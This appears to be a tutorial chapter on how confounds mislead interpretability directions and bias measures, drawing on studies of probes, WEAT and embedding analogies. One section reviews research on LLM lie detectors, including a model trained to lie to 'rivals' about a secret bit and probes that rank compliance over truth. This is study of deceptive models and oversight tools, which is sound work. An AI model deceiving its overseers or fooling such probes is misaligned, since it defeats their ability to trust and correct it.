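A direction can beat every random baseline and still order items by something other than the concept it is named after. The usual reason is a *confound*, another property that varies with the concept, like name frequency in the earlier example of animal sizes. Random baselines can't detect a confound, because the match with the concept is not due to chance or overfitting.

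### How a difference of means picks up a second property

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for formality and has 100 formal and 100 informal emails, and 80 of the formal emails are long but only 20 of the informal ones are. In the model's representation, being formal moves an email by 1 along the first coordinate, and being long moves it by 3 along the second. The model represents the two properties separately, but the formal emails average (1, 2.4) and the informal ones average (0, 0.6), so the difference between the means is (1, 1.8).

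Along this direction, a long informal email has a dot product of 5.4 and a short formal one has a dot product of 1. Every long email ranks above every short one, and formality only affects the order among emails of the same length. Even so, the direction separates formal from informal emails with an AUROC of 0.96. If half of the formal emails and half of the informal emails were long, the AUROC would be only 0.75.

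In general, if the concept moves an item by *a* and the second property moves it by *b*, the difference of means is

*a* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) *b*

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of the two groups that have the second property. The direction leans further towards that property the more unevenly it is distributed and the more strongly the model represents it.

A probe can avoid the problem if the concept is easy to read by itself, because using email length then doesn't help the probe. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained probes on sentences with four labelled concepts and made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated. The probes identified the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. The probes learned from over 380,000 artificial sentences, far more than most studies use.

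A probe trained on a small sample is more likely to rely on whatever correlates with the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For a concept such as "horse", they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to recognise those images. The second probes were trained without any examples of their concepts, but their accuracy averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing.

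The two directions had a mean cosine of 0.62. Some of that similarity arises because the first probe selected the second probe's training images. The 74% is stronger evidence that much of a probe's accuracy can come from features that accompany the concept but aren't part of it. However, some of the mistaken images may share real parts of the concept, as a cow has four legs like a horse.

### Correctness or probability?

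Language models usually give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so a "correctness" direction might just rank answers by probability. Yu, Li and colleagues argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that this explains many directions named after correctness, safety or social bias.

They define the *answer basin* of an answer *a* to a question *q* as the set of all continuations that give that answer. The *mass* of the answer is their total probability:

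*m*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *q*), summed over all continuations *y* that give *a*

If a model writes "12" with probability 0.3 and "The answer is 12" with probability 0.2, and has no other way of giving that answer, the mass of 12 is 0.5. For math problems, Yu and colleagues estimate the mass by sampling many solutions and counting how often each answer appears. For multiple-choice questions, they show the options in different orders, average the model's raw scores for the letters that stand for each answer, and convert the averages into probabilities.

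To separate correctness from mass, the researchers built two training sets from pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer has much more mass in the aligned pairs, and the wrong answer does in the conflicting pairs. The correct answer is labeled positive in both sets. The researchers then used the trained probes to choose answers to the same held-out questions. Their baseline was to pick the answer text with the highest average log-probability per token.

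This test covered four models and three benchmarks, which deal with science questions, social bias and safety. In all twelve combinations, the probe trained on aligned pairs beat the baseline and the probe trained on conflicting pairs fell below it.

Another set of probes saw only wrong answers. For each of 100 questions, Yu and colleagues took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass and trained the probe to rank the first above the second. These probes still picked correct answers more often than the baseline did:

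| Model | Science: baseline (%) | Science: wrong-only probe (%) | Safety: baseline (%) | Safety: wrong-only probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |

The probes probably learned to rank answers by probability mass, which is usually highest for the correct answer. A probe can therefore pick correct answers to new questions without having found a direction for correctness. The margins over the baseline are weaker evidence, because the baseline scores each answer text separately, while the masses are measured with all the options shown to the model together.

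It is less clear that ordinary correctness probes are mass probes. Mass predicts the label perfectly within each training set, so a probe can succeed by reading mass even if the model represents correctness separately. The conflicting pairs also come from questions where the model gives more mass to a wrong answer. It may not have learned the right one, in which case there is no correctness signal for the probe to find.

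The effect was smaller when a model reasoned through mathematics problems before answering. Training on aligned pairs gave 78.7% correct choices on 188 test questions and training on conflicting pairs gave 70.7%, a gap of 15 questions. In a comparison of the four main models on the same benchmark, both probes beat the baseline for Gemma-3-4B. The study covers only question answering, mostly with fixed options, and its models come from two families and have at most 14 billion parameters. (It also reports that steering along such a direction can favour wrong answers.)

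### Truth and the properties that accompany it

A stronger test uses questions that the model can answer and makes the false answer more probable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B by showing it wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers. A probe that ranks answers by probability should then put false answers above true ones. Several probes still ranked the true answers first, which counts against the idea that every truth direction orders answers by probability.

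Two further tests separate truth from other properties. In one, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the other, the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

| What the probe learned to tell apart | Probability | Character's belief | Compliance |
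|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Lies and honest answers, after asking "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

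An AUROC of 0.032 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, whose training data include questions where the prompt requires a false answer. Those data separate truth from compliance and probability, so the probe's success on these two tests is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge.

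In their other, more informative experiment, they had models play characters such as a flat-earther, then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. The new probe reached 0.976 on Llama, while the earlier ones ranged from 0.325 to 0.901. But on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored only 0.171 in this experiment, even though it had passed all three confound tests almost perfectly. An unidentified confound is probably responsible.

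*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how truth and compliance can be confounded. If the truthful answer is also the requested answer throughout the training data, the two properties have identical labels, which Jayabahu calls *perfect aliasing*. In his experiment, a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should tell it to an ally but give a rival the opposite. He trained one probe only on conversations with allies, where the truthful answer and the requested answer are always the same.

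In conversations with rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposites, so this probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, the probe scored 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth, so the truth was still linearly readable, although this second probe had about twice as many examples and may have relied on a copy of the bit from the prompt.

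Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. This would help explain why probes with different training data pass different tests.

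### Concepts that overlap in language

Some confounds come from the concepts themselves, not from a badly chosen training set. In surveys, people's ratings of words on one scale, such as kind–cruel, correlate strongly with their ratings on others, such as soft–hard. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in the input embeddings of Gemma 3 models. They built 28 axes, each from ten pairs of opposites, and projected 301 words onto them. The scores correlated with human ratings on the matching scales at 0.3 to 0.7.

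Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in scores on the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated and equally variable, three components would account for about 11%. The first component ran from bad to good in every Gemma model, so a ranking from cruel to kind is partly a ranking from bad to good.

Anisotropy could produce some of this overlap, because even unrelated directions give similar rankings when a few directions dominate the space. But it wouldn't explain why the same scales overlap in the model and in people. The correlations between scales in Gemma-3-12B matched those in the survey at 0.82.

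A kind–cruel axis that matches human ratings of kindness might still measure only good versus bad, since a pure good–bad axis would also match those ratings. A stricter check is whether the kind–cruel axis matches ratings of kindness better than ratings of beauty or health.

### Holding other properties fixed

The simplest way to remove a confound is to choose examples that don't differ in it. If the researcher uses only long emails, the difference between the formal and informal means is (1, 0), which is exactly the formality direction. For image classifiers, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise recommends finding the direction of a confound using training images from only one class, because otherwise the direction mixes the confound with the features of the class.

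With many overlapping concepts, there may be too few matching examples. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, instead label every image for all 256 concepts in a fixed list and estimate their effects together:

*B* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y*/*n* + α*I*)⁻¹ *Y*ᵀ*Z*/*n*

Here *Y* contains the labels and *Z* the representations of *n* images, both with their averages subtracted. Each row of *B* estimates the *partial effect* of one concept, which is how the representation changes with that concept when the others stay the same. The term α*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or highly correlated. For the 200 emails and α = 0, the formula gives (1, 0) for formality and (0, 3) for length.

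Zhou and Gerych measured overlap as the root mean square of the cosines between different concept directions. It was .171 for differences of means and .111 for partial effects in the same space. Retraining the final layers to push the directions apart lowered it to .057. Random directions in their 256-dimensional space would have an overlap of about .063 (1/√256).

The retrained version was worse at detecting whether a concept was present, with an average AUROC of .868 compared with .907 for differences of means. A correlated concept is a useful clue if the aim is only to sort images. The method also can't control for a concept that is missing from the list, and its labels come from another AI model, which may make mistakes.

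To check a finished ranking, a researcher can use the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between two variables after removing what a third one predicts linearly. If *X* is the projection score, *Y* the rating and *Z* the suspected confound, it is

*r*(*XY*·*Z*) = (*r*(*XY*) − *r*(*XZ*) *r*(*YZ*)) / √((1 − *r*(*XZ*)²)(1 − *r*(*YZ*)²))

Suppose that, across a set of animals, size correlates at 0.6 with both projection score and name frequency. If score and frequency correlate at 0.9, the partial correlation between score and size, controlling for frequency, is only 0.17, so frequency explains most of the original correlation. If score and frequency correlate at 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.55, and most of the original correlation remains.

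Predicting *X* and *Y* from *Z* by linear regression and then correlating the two sets of errors gives the same number, and this method also works with several confounds. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this method, and for the Spearman version it first converts the variables to ranks.

A partial correlation can leave part of a confound in place if the researcher measures the confound badly. Suppose true name frequency correlates at 0.9 with the score and 0.6 with size, and the score and size correlate at 0.54. The partial correlation between score and size, controlling for true frequency, is then zero. But if the researcher estimates frequency from a small collection of texts, and the estimate correlates at only 0.8 with the true value, the partial correlation is typically about 0.32.

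Controlling for many variables also requires many items, so a list of fifty words can support only a few controls. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) simulated images for which they knew which concepts influenced an image classifier. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones increased 8- to 12-fold. A measure based on partial correlation didn't have this problem, but it needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy of the researchers' own method, whose error levelled off at about 250 images.

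### Comparing a direction with confound directions

Researchers can also measure how closely a direction aligns with the directions of known confounds. Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, trained a model on about 794,000 molecules written as strings of symbols, then fitted directions for chemical properties. They worried that these directions might reflect the strings rather than the chemistry. The number of atoms other than hydrogen, for instance, had a Spearman correlation of 0.976 with string length.

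The researchers fitted directions for four features of the strings: length, branch symbols, ring symbols, and the variety of symbols. For each property direction, they took the largest absolute cosine with any of these four directions and compared it with the same figure for random directions, which is typically below 0.1 in 256 dimensions. The median for the property directions was far higher. Shuffling the property values before fitting made the predictions useless, so the original directions passed a null baseline even though they overlapped strongly with these confounds.

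They then predicted each property from the four string features and fitted new directions to what those features did not predict. The median overlap fell but stayed above the random level. For the number of atoms, R² dropped from 0.975 to 0.655. For the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds, it dropped only from 0.895 to 0.831, so string features explain little of that result.

### When the other property is part of the concept

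A high overlap with a confound direction isn't always a fault. Elabid and colleagues also studied a measure of molecular complexity, which had a correlation of 0.90 with string length. Complex molecules tend to have more atoms, branches and rings, which make the string longer. Controlling for the four string features lowered R² from 0.951 to 0.701, but this also removed some of the variation in complexity itself.

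*The regression trap* describes the same problem in psychology. When the definitions of two constructs overlap, the variance they share belongs to both, so holding one constant removes part of the other. Being good is part of being kind, so a kind–cruel axis with all goodness removed would measure something like how kind a thing is relative to how good it is, rather than kindness in the ordinary sense. When Kozlowski and colleagues rescaled the embeddings to remove correlations between their dimensions, average agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%.

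Whether a property is a confound depends on what the researcher claims to measure. Answer mass, the probability a model assigns to an answer, is a confound if the direction is supposed to track correctness, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. But if the researcher claims only that the direction tracks which answers the model favours, answer mass is close to the concept itself, and removing it would leave little to measure.

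One way to distinguish a property from the concept is to check whether the property can change while the concept stays the same. Removing atoms from a molecule changes its size, but writing the same molecule as a longer string doesn't. Statistical control can hardly separate the number of atoms from string length when the two correlate at 0.976. A researcher can instead write each molecule in several ways and check whether its score changes with string length.

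## How have rankings of social bias gone wrong?

Several well-known measurements of social bias turned out to reflect not only stereotypes but also the words researchers chose to define an axis, how common the words were, or a software rule that excluded the unbiased answer. Most of the known cases involve word embeddings, because researchers can retrain an embedding on altered text and check how much of the measured bias remains. Usually, a weaker or narrower version of the finding still held.

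### The gender axis and the association test

The first standard measure is projection onto a gender axis, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used to rank occupations. They measured the bias of a whole embedding as the average absolute cosine between the gender direction and the words that ought to be neutral. For 327 occupations the average was 0.08, which they took to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But an isotropic random direction in 300 dimensions would be expected to give about √(2/(300π)), or 0.046, so their average was less than twice that of an arbitrary direction. Their ranking is better evidence than this average, because it agreed to some extent with people's ratings of the same occupations.

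The second measure, the *Word Embedding Association Test* or WEAT, compares two groups of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant words. The researcher chooses two sets of *target words*, X and Y (say, science and arts words), and two sets of *attribute words*, A and B (say, male and female terms). The score of a single word *w* is

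s(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over A − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over B

This amounts to scoring words along an averaged difference, so the attribute words are the seed words of an axis. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, and the effect size is

*d* = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all target scores

Suppose "physics" scores 0.10, "chemistry" 0.06, "poetry" −0.04 and "dance" −0.08. The mean score of the two science words is 0.14 higher than that of the two arts words. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.073, gives an effect size of 1.92. That is close to the maximum of 2, even though each word is almost equally close to the male and female terms.

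To compute the p-value, Caliskan and colleagues pool the target words and divide them into two sets of equal size in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger test statistic than the original division. The attribute words and all the vectors stay fixed. (Caliskan and colleagues write that they permute the attribute words, but their formula permutes the target words.) A small p-value therefore shows that the two target sets lie apart on this axis, but not that the axis measures gender or pleasantness.

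Two sets of words can easily lie apart on an axis, because words with related meanings have similar vectors. Suppose the vectors for 25 flower words scatter equally in all directions around their average, at a typical distance of 1, and the vectors for 25 insect words do the same around theirs. If the two averages are also 1 apart, the flowers would lie significantly above the insects at the 5% level on about a third of axes chosen uniformly at random, and significantly below them on another third.

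The paper's better evidence is the consistency of its results. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists and predictions from earlier studies of people, and all ten tests came out in the predicted direction, with effect sizes from 1.06 to 1.81. If the tests were independent, arbitrary axes would match all ten predictions about once in a thousand attempts, but several tests use the same words, so they aren't fully independent.

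### Results that depend on the chosen words

Because the permutation test never changes the attribute words, it can't detect a result that depends on them. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed that they could produce opposite findings about doors and curtains by choosing different words for male and female:

| Attribute words | Effect size | p-value | Reported result for "door" compared with "curtain" |
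|---|---|---|---|
| masculine vs feminine | 2.0 | 0.0 | more male |
| girlish vs boyish | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman vs man | 2.0 | 0.0 | more female |

With one word in each target set, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however large or small that difference is.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the results with a p-value of zero highly significant, but the zero comes from how the formula counts. Two target words can be assigned to the two sets in only two ways, so the p-value is 0 if the real division has the larger statistic and 0.5 if it has the smaller one. If the count includes the real division, as Phipson and Smyth recommend, the p-value can't go below 0.5, so none of the three results is significant. The reversal is still a problem, since "masculine" and "feminine" should define much the same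 axis as "man" and "woman". But it doesn't refute the ten original tests, which used at least seven attribute words per set, from lists that psychologists had already published.

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers to find out how researchers choose seed words. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier work. Some sets nearly guaranteed the result they were meant to test for. One set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it would link housework to women in almost any text, and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

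Antoniak and Mimno also measured the *coherence* of an axis. They ranked the whole vocabulary along it, took the absolute difference between the mean ranks of the two seed sets, and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. They also generated artificial seed sets, each made up of a random word and its four nearest neighbours, to compare with the published ones.

| One end | Other end | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
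| mile, miles, yards, yard, feet | example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand | 1.000 |
| career words | family words | 0.933 |
| female words (sister, mother, aunt…) | male words (brother, father, uncle…) | 0.909 |
| female words (countrywoman, sororal, witches…) | male words (countryman, fraternal, wizards…) | 0.375 |
| Asian surnames | Chinese surnames | 0.110 |
| Black surnames | white surnames | 0.050 |

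The axis from "mile" to "example" separates its ends almost perfectly, but it is hard to name a quality it could measure. High coherence shows only that the two seed sets differ, as two unrelated groups of similar words usually do. The comparison isn't exact, because the first row comes from *New York Times* articles and the others from Wikipedia.

Low coherence is more informative, since an axis that can't separate its own seeds is unlikely to order other words sensibly. The lists of Black and white surnames both include "harris" and "robinson". In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022) rewrote the analysis from scratch and reproduced most of the results. They attributed the low scores for names partly to such duplicates.

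The choice of seed words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They took six published sets of female words and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words, once in romance reviews and once in history and biography reviews. The two genres hardly differed with some sets and differed a lot with others.

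How the words are paired also matters if the axis is the first principal component of the differences between paired words. When Antoniak and Mimno scrambled the usual gender pairs, the dominant component disappeared, which suggests that the correctly paired axis captures something about gender. For social class, the scrambled pairs gave a component that explained more variation than the one from the intended pairs. Even the gender axis mixed gender with other topics. In *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016, its male end included "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a baseball pitcher.

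### Common words and rare words

Cosine similarity can also make a neutral word look biased if one attribute word is more common than the other. In GloVe and skip-gram, the two most widely used kinds of embedding, frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 5 and a dot product of 3 with the vectors for both "pleasant" (length 3) and "unpleasant" (length 2). The cosines are 3/15 = 0.2 and 3/10 = 0.3, so the word seems to lean toward "unpleasant" only because "unpleasant" is rarer and has a shorter vector. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that a neutral word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

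A word's frequency also affects the direction of its vector. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) scored words by their average cosine similarity with eight female terms minus their average cosine similarity with eight male terms. In a standard GloVe embedding, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words scored as male on average, and rarer words scored as female. This pattern might have reflected the text itself, if common words occur more often in male contexts.

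To check this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled the 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia five times and trained new embeddings on the shuffled text. Shuffling preserved each word's frequency but removed its context, so the scores could not reflect gender stereotypes. In both GloVe and skip-gram embeddings, more common words still scored as more male, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. They suggest this happens because the embeddings place common words near other common words, and "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia compared with 3.5 million for "she".

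They compared this with a measure that uses word counts directly:

bias(*x*) = log [*P*(*x* | near female terms) / *P*(*x* | near male terms)]

If "nurse" makes up 0.04% of the words near female terms and 0.01% of those near male terms, its bias is log 4, or about 1.39. This measure showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the real or the shuffled text, although its values were skewed slightly toward male throughout. It is also noisy for rare words and misses associations between words that share contexts but seldom occur together.

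The shuffled corpora show that the artifact exists, but not how much of an ordinary gender ranking it explains. The effect sizes divide the average score by the spread among words of similar frequency, and shuffling may have changed that spread. A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), comes closer to showing how much the artifact matters. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues randomly deleted sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. Random deletion leaves the typical contexts of "he" unchanged, so the gender ranking should hardly change.

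With GloVe, the ranking partly reversed. "War" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". Scores along the african–european and rich–poor axes shifted in a similar way when one of the two words became rarer. A thousandfold cut in a word's frequency is far more extreme than the natural gap between "he" and "she", so ordinary rankings are probably less distorted than this one. But a thousandfold gap is plausible when a researcher compares a common group label with a rare one.

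Some findings about gender don't depend on cosines. Ethayarajh and colleagues projected word vectors at their original length onto gender directions, then compared the scores with those implied by word counts in the training text. For 200 randomly chosen words, which they expected to be neutral, the average absolute score was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding, so the embedding had amplified the stereotypes. The text scores depend on two estimated constants, but errors in these would affect both groups similarly.

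Scores for single words are less dependable. The score for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative numbers mean female. "Doctor" also leaned slightly female in both the text and the embedding, contrary to the stereotype.

### "Laws" of changing meaning

Researchers had already used shuffled text to expose a frequency artifact in research on how words change meaning. Linguists had trained embeddings on books from successive decades and ranked words by how far their vectors moved, measured by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine). From such rankings they proposed three laws: frequent words change less, words with many meanings change more, and words typical of their category change less ("robin", for example, is a more typical bird than "parrot").

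In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested the laws on text in which no meanings could have changed. Dubossarsky and Grossman had helped propose the law about typical words. The team took five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and randomly shuffled them across the decades, so that every "decade" contained the same mixture. In a second control, they drew 30 samples from 1999 alone.

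Frequent words seem to change less than rare ones even when no word changes meaning, because their vectors contain less sampling noise. Suppose that in every decade a word occurs next to "sea" half the time and next to "sky" the other half. If it occurs once per decade, its count vectors from two decades are equally likely to be identical or perpendicular, so the average cosine distance is 0.5. If it occurs thousands of times per decade, both vectors are split almost evenly between the two neighbors, and the distance is nearly zero. Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that for vectors of length one, the expected cosine distance between two samples of the same word equals the total variance of its vector.

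Across individual words, the correlation between frequency and change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. They also fitted statistical models that predict change from a word's properties, and compared how much of the variation these explained:

| Properties in the model | Real text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |
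| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |
| Frequency, with uncompressed vectors | 8% | 0% |

The last row uses vectors made from word counts without the usual compression to 300 dimensions. Reweighting the counts mostly removes the artifact, but compression brings it back because it distorts rare words more than common ones.

A small effect of frequency remained, since the effect was larger in the real text in every comparison. Typicality also seemed to have some effect, though much less than the original study reported. The number of meanings was so closely tied to frequency that it added almost nothing. Studies of how stereotypes change over decades need the same control, because the vectors for rare occupations and names move between periods by chance alone.

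### Analogies that excluded the obvious answer

The most famous finding about bias in embeddings is probably "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", which gave Bolukbasi and colleagues their title. To complete an analogy of this kind, the software looks for the word *d* with the highest value of

cos(*d*, woman) − cos(*d*, man) + cos(*d*, computer programmer)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard software bars the three input words from the answer. "Computer programmer" could therefore never come first, although it is arguably the unbiased answer. They removed this rule and repeated the best-known queries on the same Google News embedding:

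| Query | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The new answers aren't evidence that the embedding is unbiased, because without the rule the formula tends to return the word it started from. "Man" and "woman" have similar vectors, so the first two terms nearly cancel for most words, while the third reaches its maximum of 1 for "computer programmer" itself. The formula also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies drops from 74% to 21%. The query can hardly measure bias, since the rule forces it to return a different word and, without the rule, it returns the same word almost automatically.

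Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a procedure that is less open to this criticism because it searches for pairs of words whose difference is nearly parallel to she − he. It produced 150 pairs. At least half of the crowd workers judged 72 of them to be appropriate and 29 to be gender stereotypes. Reporting the full list makes it harder to select striking examples, but identical pairs such as doctor–doctor still score zero.

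Other settings also affect the answers. The procedure limits how far apart the two words may be and uses only the 50,000 most common terms. When Nissim and colleagues varied these limits for "man is to doctor as woman is to", they got "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "doctors" and "woman". "Gynecologist" was missing from the original vocabulary because it is the 51,839th most common term.

Researchers can also look down the list of answers until they find an offensive one. A 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally run the query backwards, and the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". In a later version, they reported "warzone" as the answer to a query about Christians, Muslims and the word "familial". When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce this, "warzone" ranked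 about 7,000th on average.

Nissim and colleagues still think that embeddings contain human biases and that this is a serious problem. Their criticism also doesn't apply to the ranking of occupations along she − he, because that ranking doesn't exclude any occupation on the list.

### Do measures for current models have the same faults?

Researchers still apply both standard measures to recent models, and some of the old problems remain. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used WEAT on two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Job advertisements that stress assertiveness lay closer to male terms than those that stress caring for others, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The paper treats this as indirect evidence because it studied the hiring decisions of separate chat models. The permutation p-values also do not show whether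 other male and female terms would give the same result.

*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) added checks to the gender axis and applied it to 19 embedding models. Before ranking, Uriot measured how well each axis separates the words that define it, such as "mother" and "father", and considered bias scores along an axis unreliable if its AUROC was below 0.8. Like coherence, this can show that an axis has failed but can't confirm that a working axis is correctly named.

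Uriot also tested whether each ranking agreed with human ratings more than random scores would. This test is too easy to pass because it draws a separate random score for each word, while real projections give similar words similar scores.

Auditors may want to know whether fine-tuning, or further training on new data, has made a model more biased. But fine-tuning also changes the geometry of the model's activations, so a WEAT-style score can change even if the model's associations haven't. Fixed word embeddings don't have this problem. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, and measures whether sentences about a social group have moved toward positive or negative sentences.

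The tests covered three models, two kinds of fine-tuning and three benchmarks of biased output. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the shift correlated with the change in the model's output, with a strength of up to 0.84. On two of the benchmarks, the shift was also better than a WEAT-style score at detecting the more biased versions. For Gemma, the smallest model, one correlation was only −0.04.

Part of this agreement may come from the study's design. Jeliński and colleagues made most of their test models by blending a version trained on harmful data with one trained on harmless data. Anything that changes steadily from one version to the other will correlate with biased output, whether or not it reflects bias. However, the relationship also held for 21 models trained separately, which supports the method.

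Researchers still dispute whether bias in representations predicts bias in behaviour. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared embedding measures with the behaviour of systems built on the embeddings, and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. It notes that WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings contain human biases, and that researchers only later used it to predict harm. Jeliński and colleagues consider the evidence since then inconclusive, and point out that the most negative results come from fixed word embeddings.

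Many audits now compare a model's answers instead of its representations, but they need similar controls. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares how often an answer changes when only the patient's identity changes with how often it changes when the prompt stays the same. The second rate is a control, like the samples from 1999 in the study of word meanings.

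The audit also shows how easily chance can produce a ranking of groups. In one condition, a Qwen model gave 12 invalid answers out of 480. Three were about Black men and three about Asian men, and none were about Black women or Hispanic women. A permutation test that shuffled the failures among the eight identities gave a p-value of 0.569, so ranking the groups by these counts would be meaningless.

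The wording of a bias test can matter as much as the choice of seed words for an axis. *BiAxisBias* (2026) therefore checks whether rankings of models by bias stay the same across five phrasings and four test procedures. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had a language model write three sets of variations for a simulated hiring task and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. For all nine concepts tested, the effect had the same sign each time, but its size was less stable. The estimated effect of better Spanish, for example, was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points. The direction of a bias is easier to establish than the order of several biases by size when runs differ this much.

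## Which interpretability findings turned out to be artifacts?

Three well-known interpretability findings turned out to be at least partly artifacts. The first was that single neurons in the language model BERT represent recognisable concepts. The second was that language models represent general and specific concepts at right angles to each other. The third was that a test of logical consistency can find the knowledge stored in a model without labelled examples. A weaker version of each finding still holds.

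### Concepts that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find what individual neurons in BERT's final layer mean. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in a sentence's vector, so sorting sentences by a neuron's value ranks them along one coordinate axis. The researchers read the top ten sentences in each ranking and looked for something they had in common.

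The top sentences for neuron 221 differed by dataset. They were questions about the meaning of particular songs in the Quora data, descriptions of events that began with a date in Wikipedia, and descriptions of characters taking out or handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, in novels. The model and the neuron were the same each time, so anyone who had used only one dataset would have confidently mislabeled the neuron.

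To find out how common this is, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

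Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns they reported. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with images. The patterns also changed with the data, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

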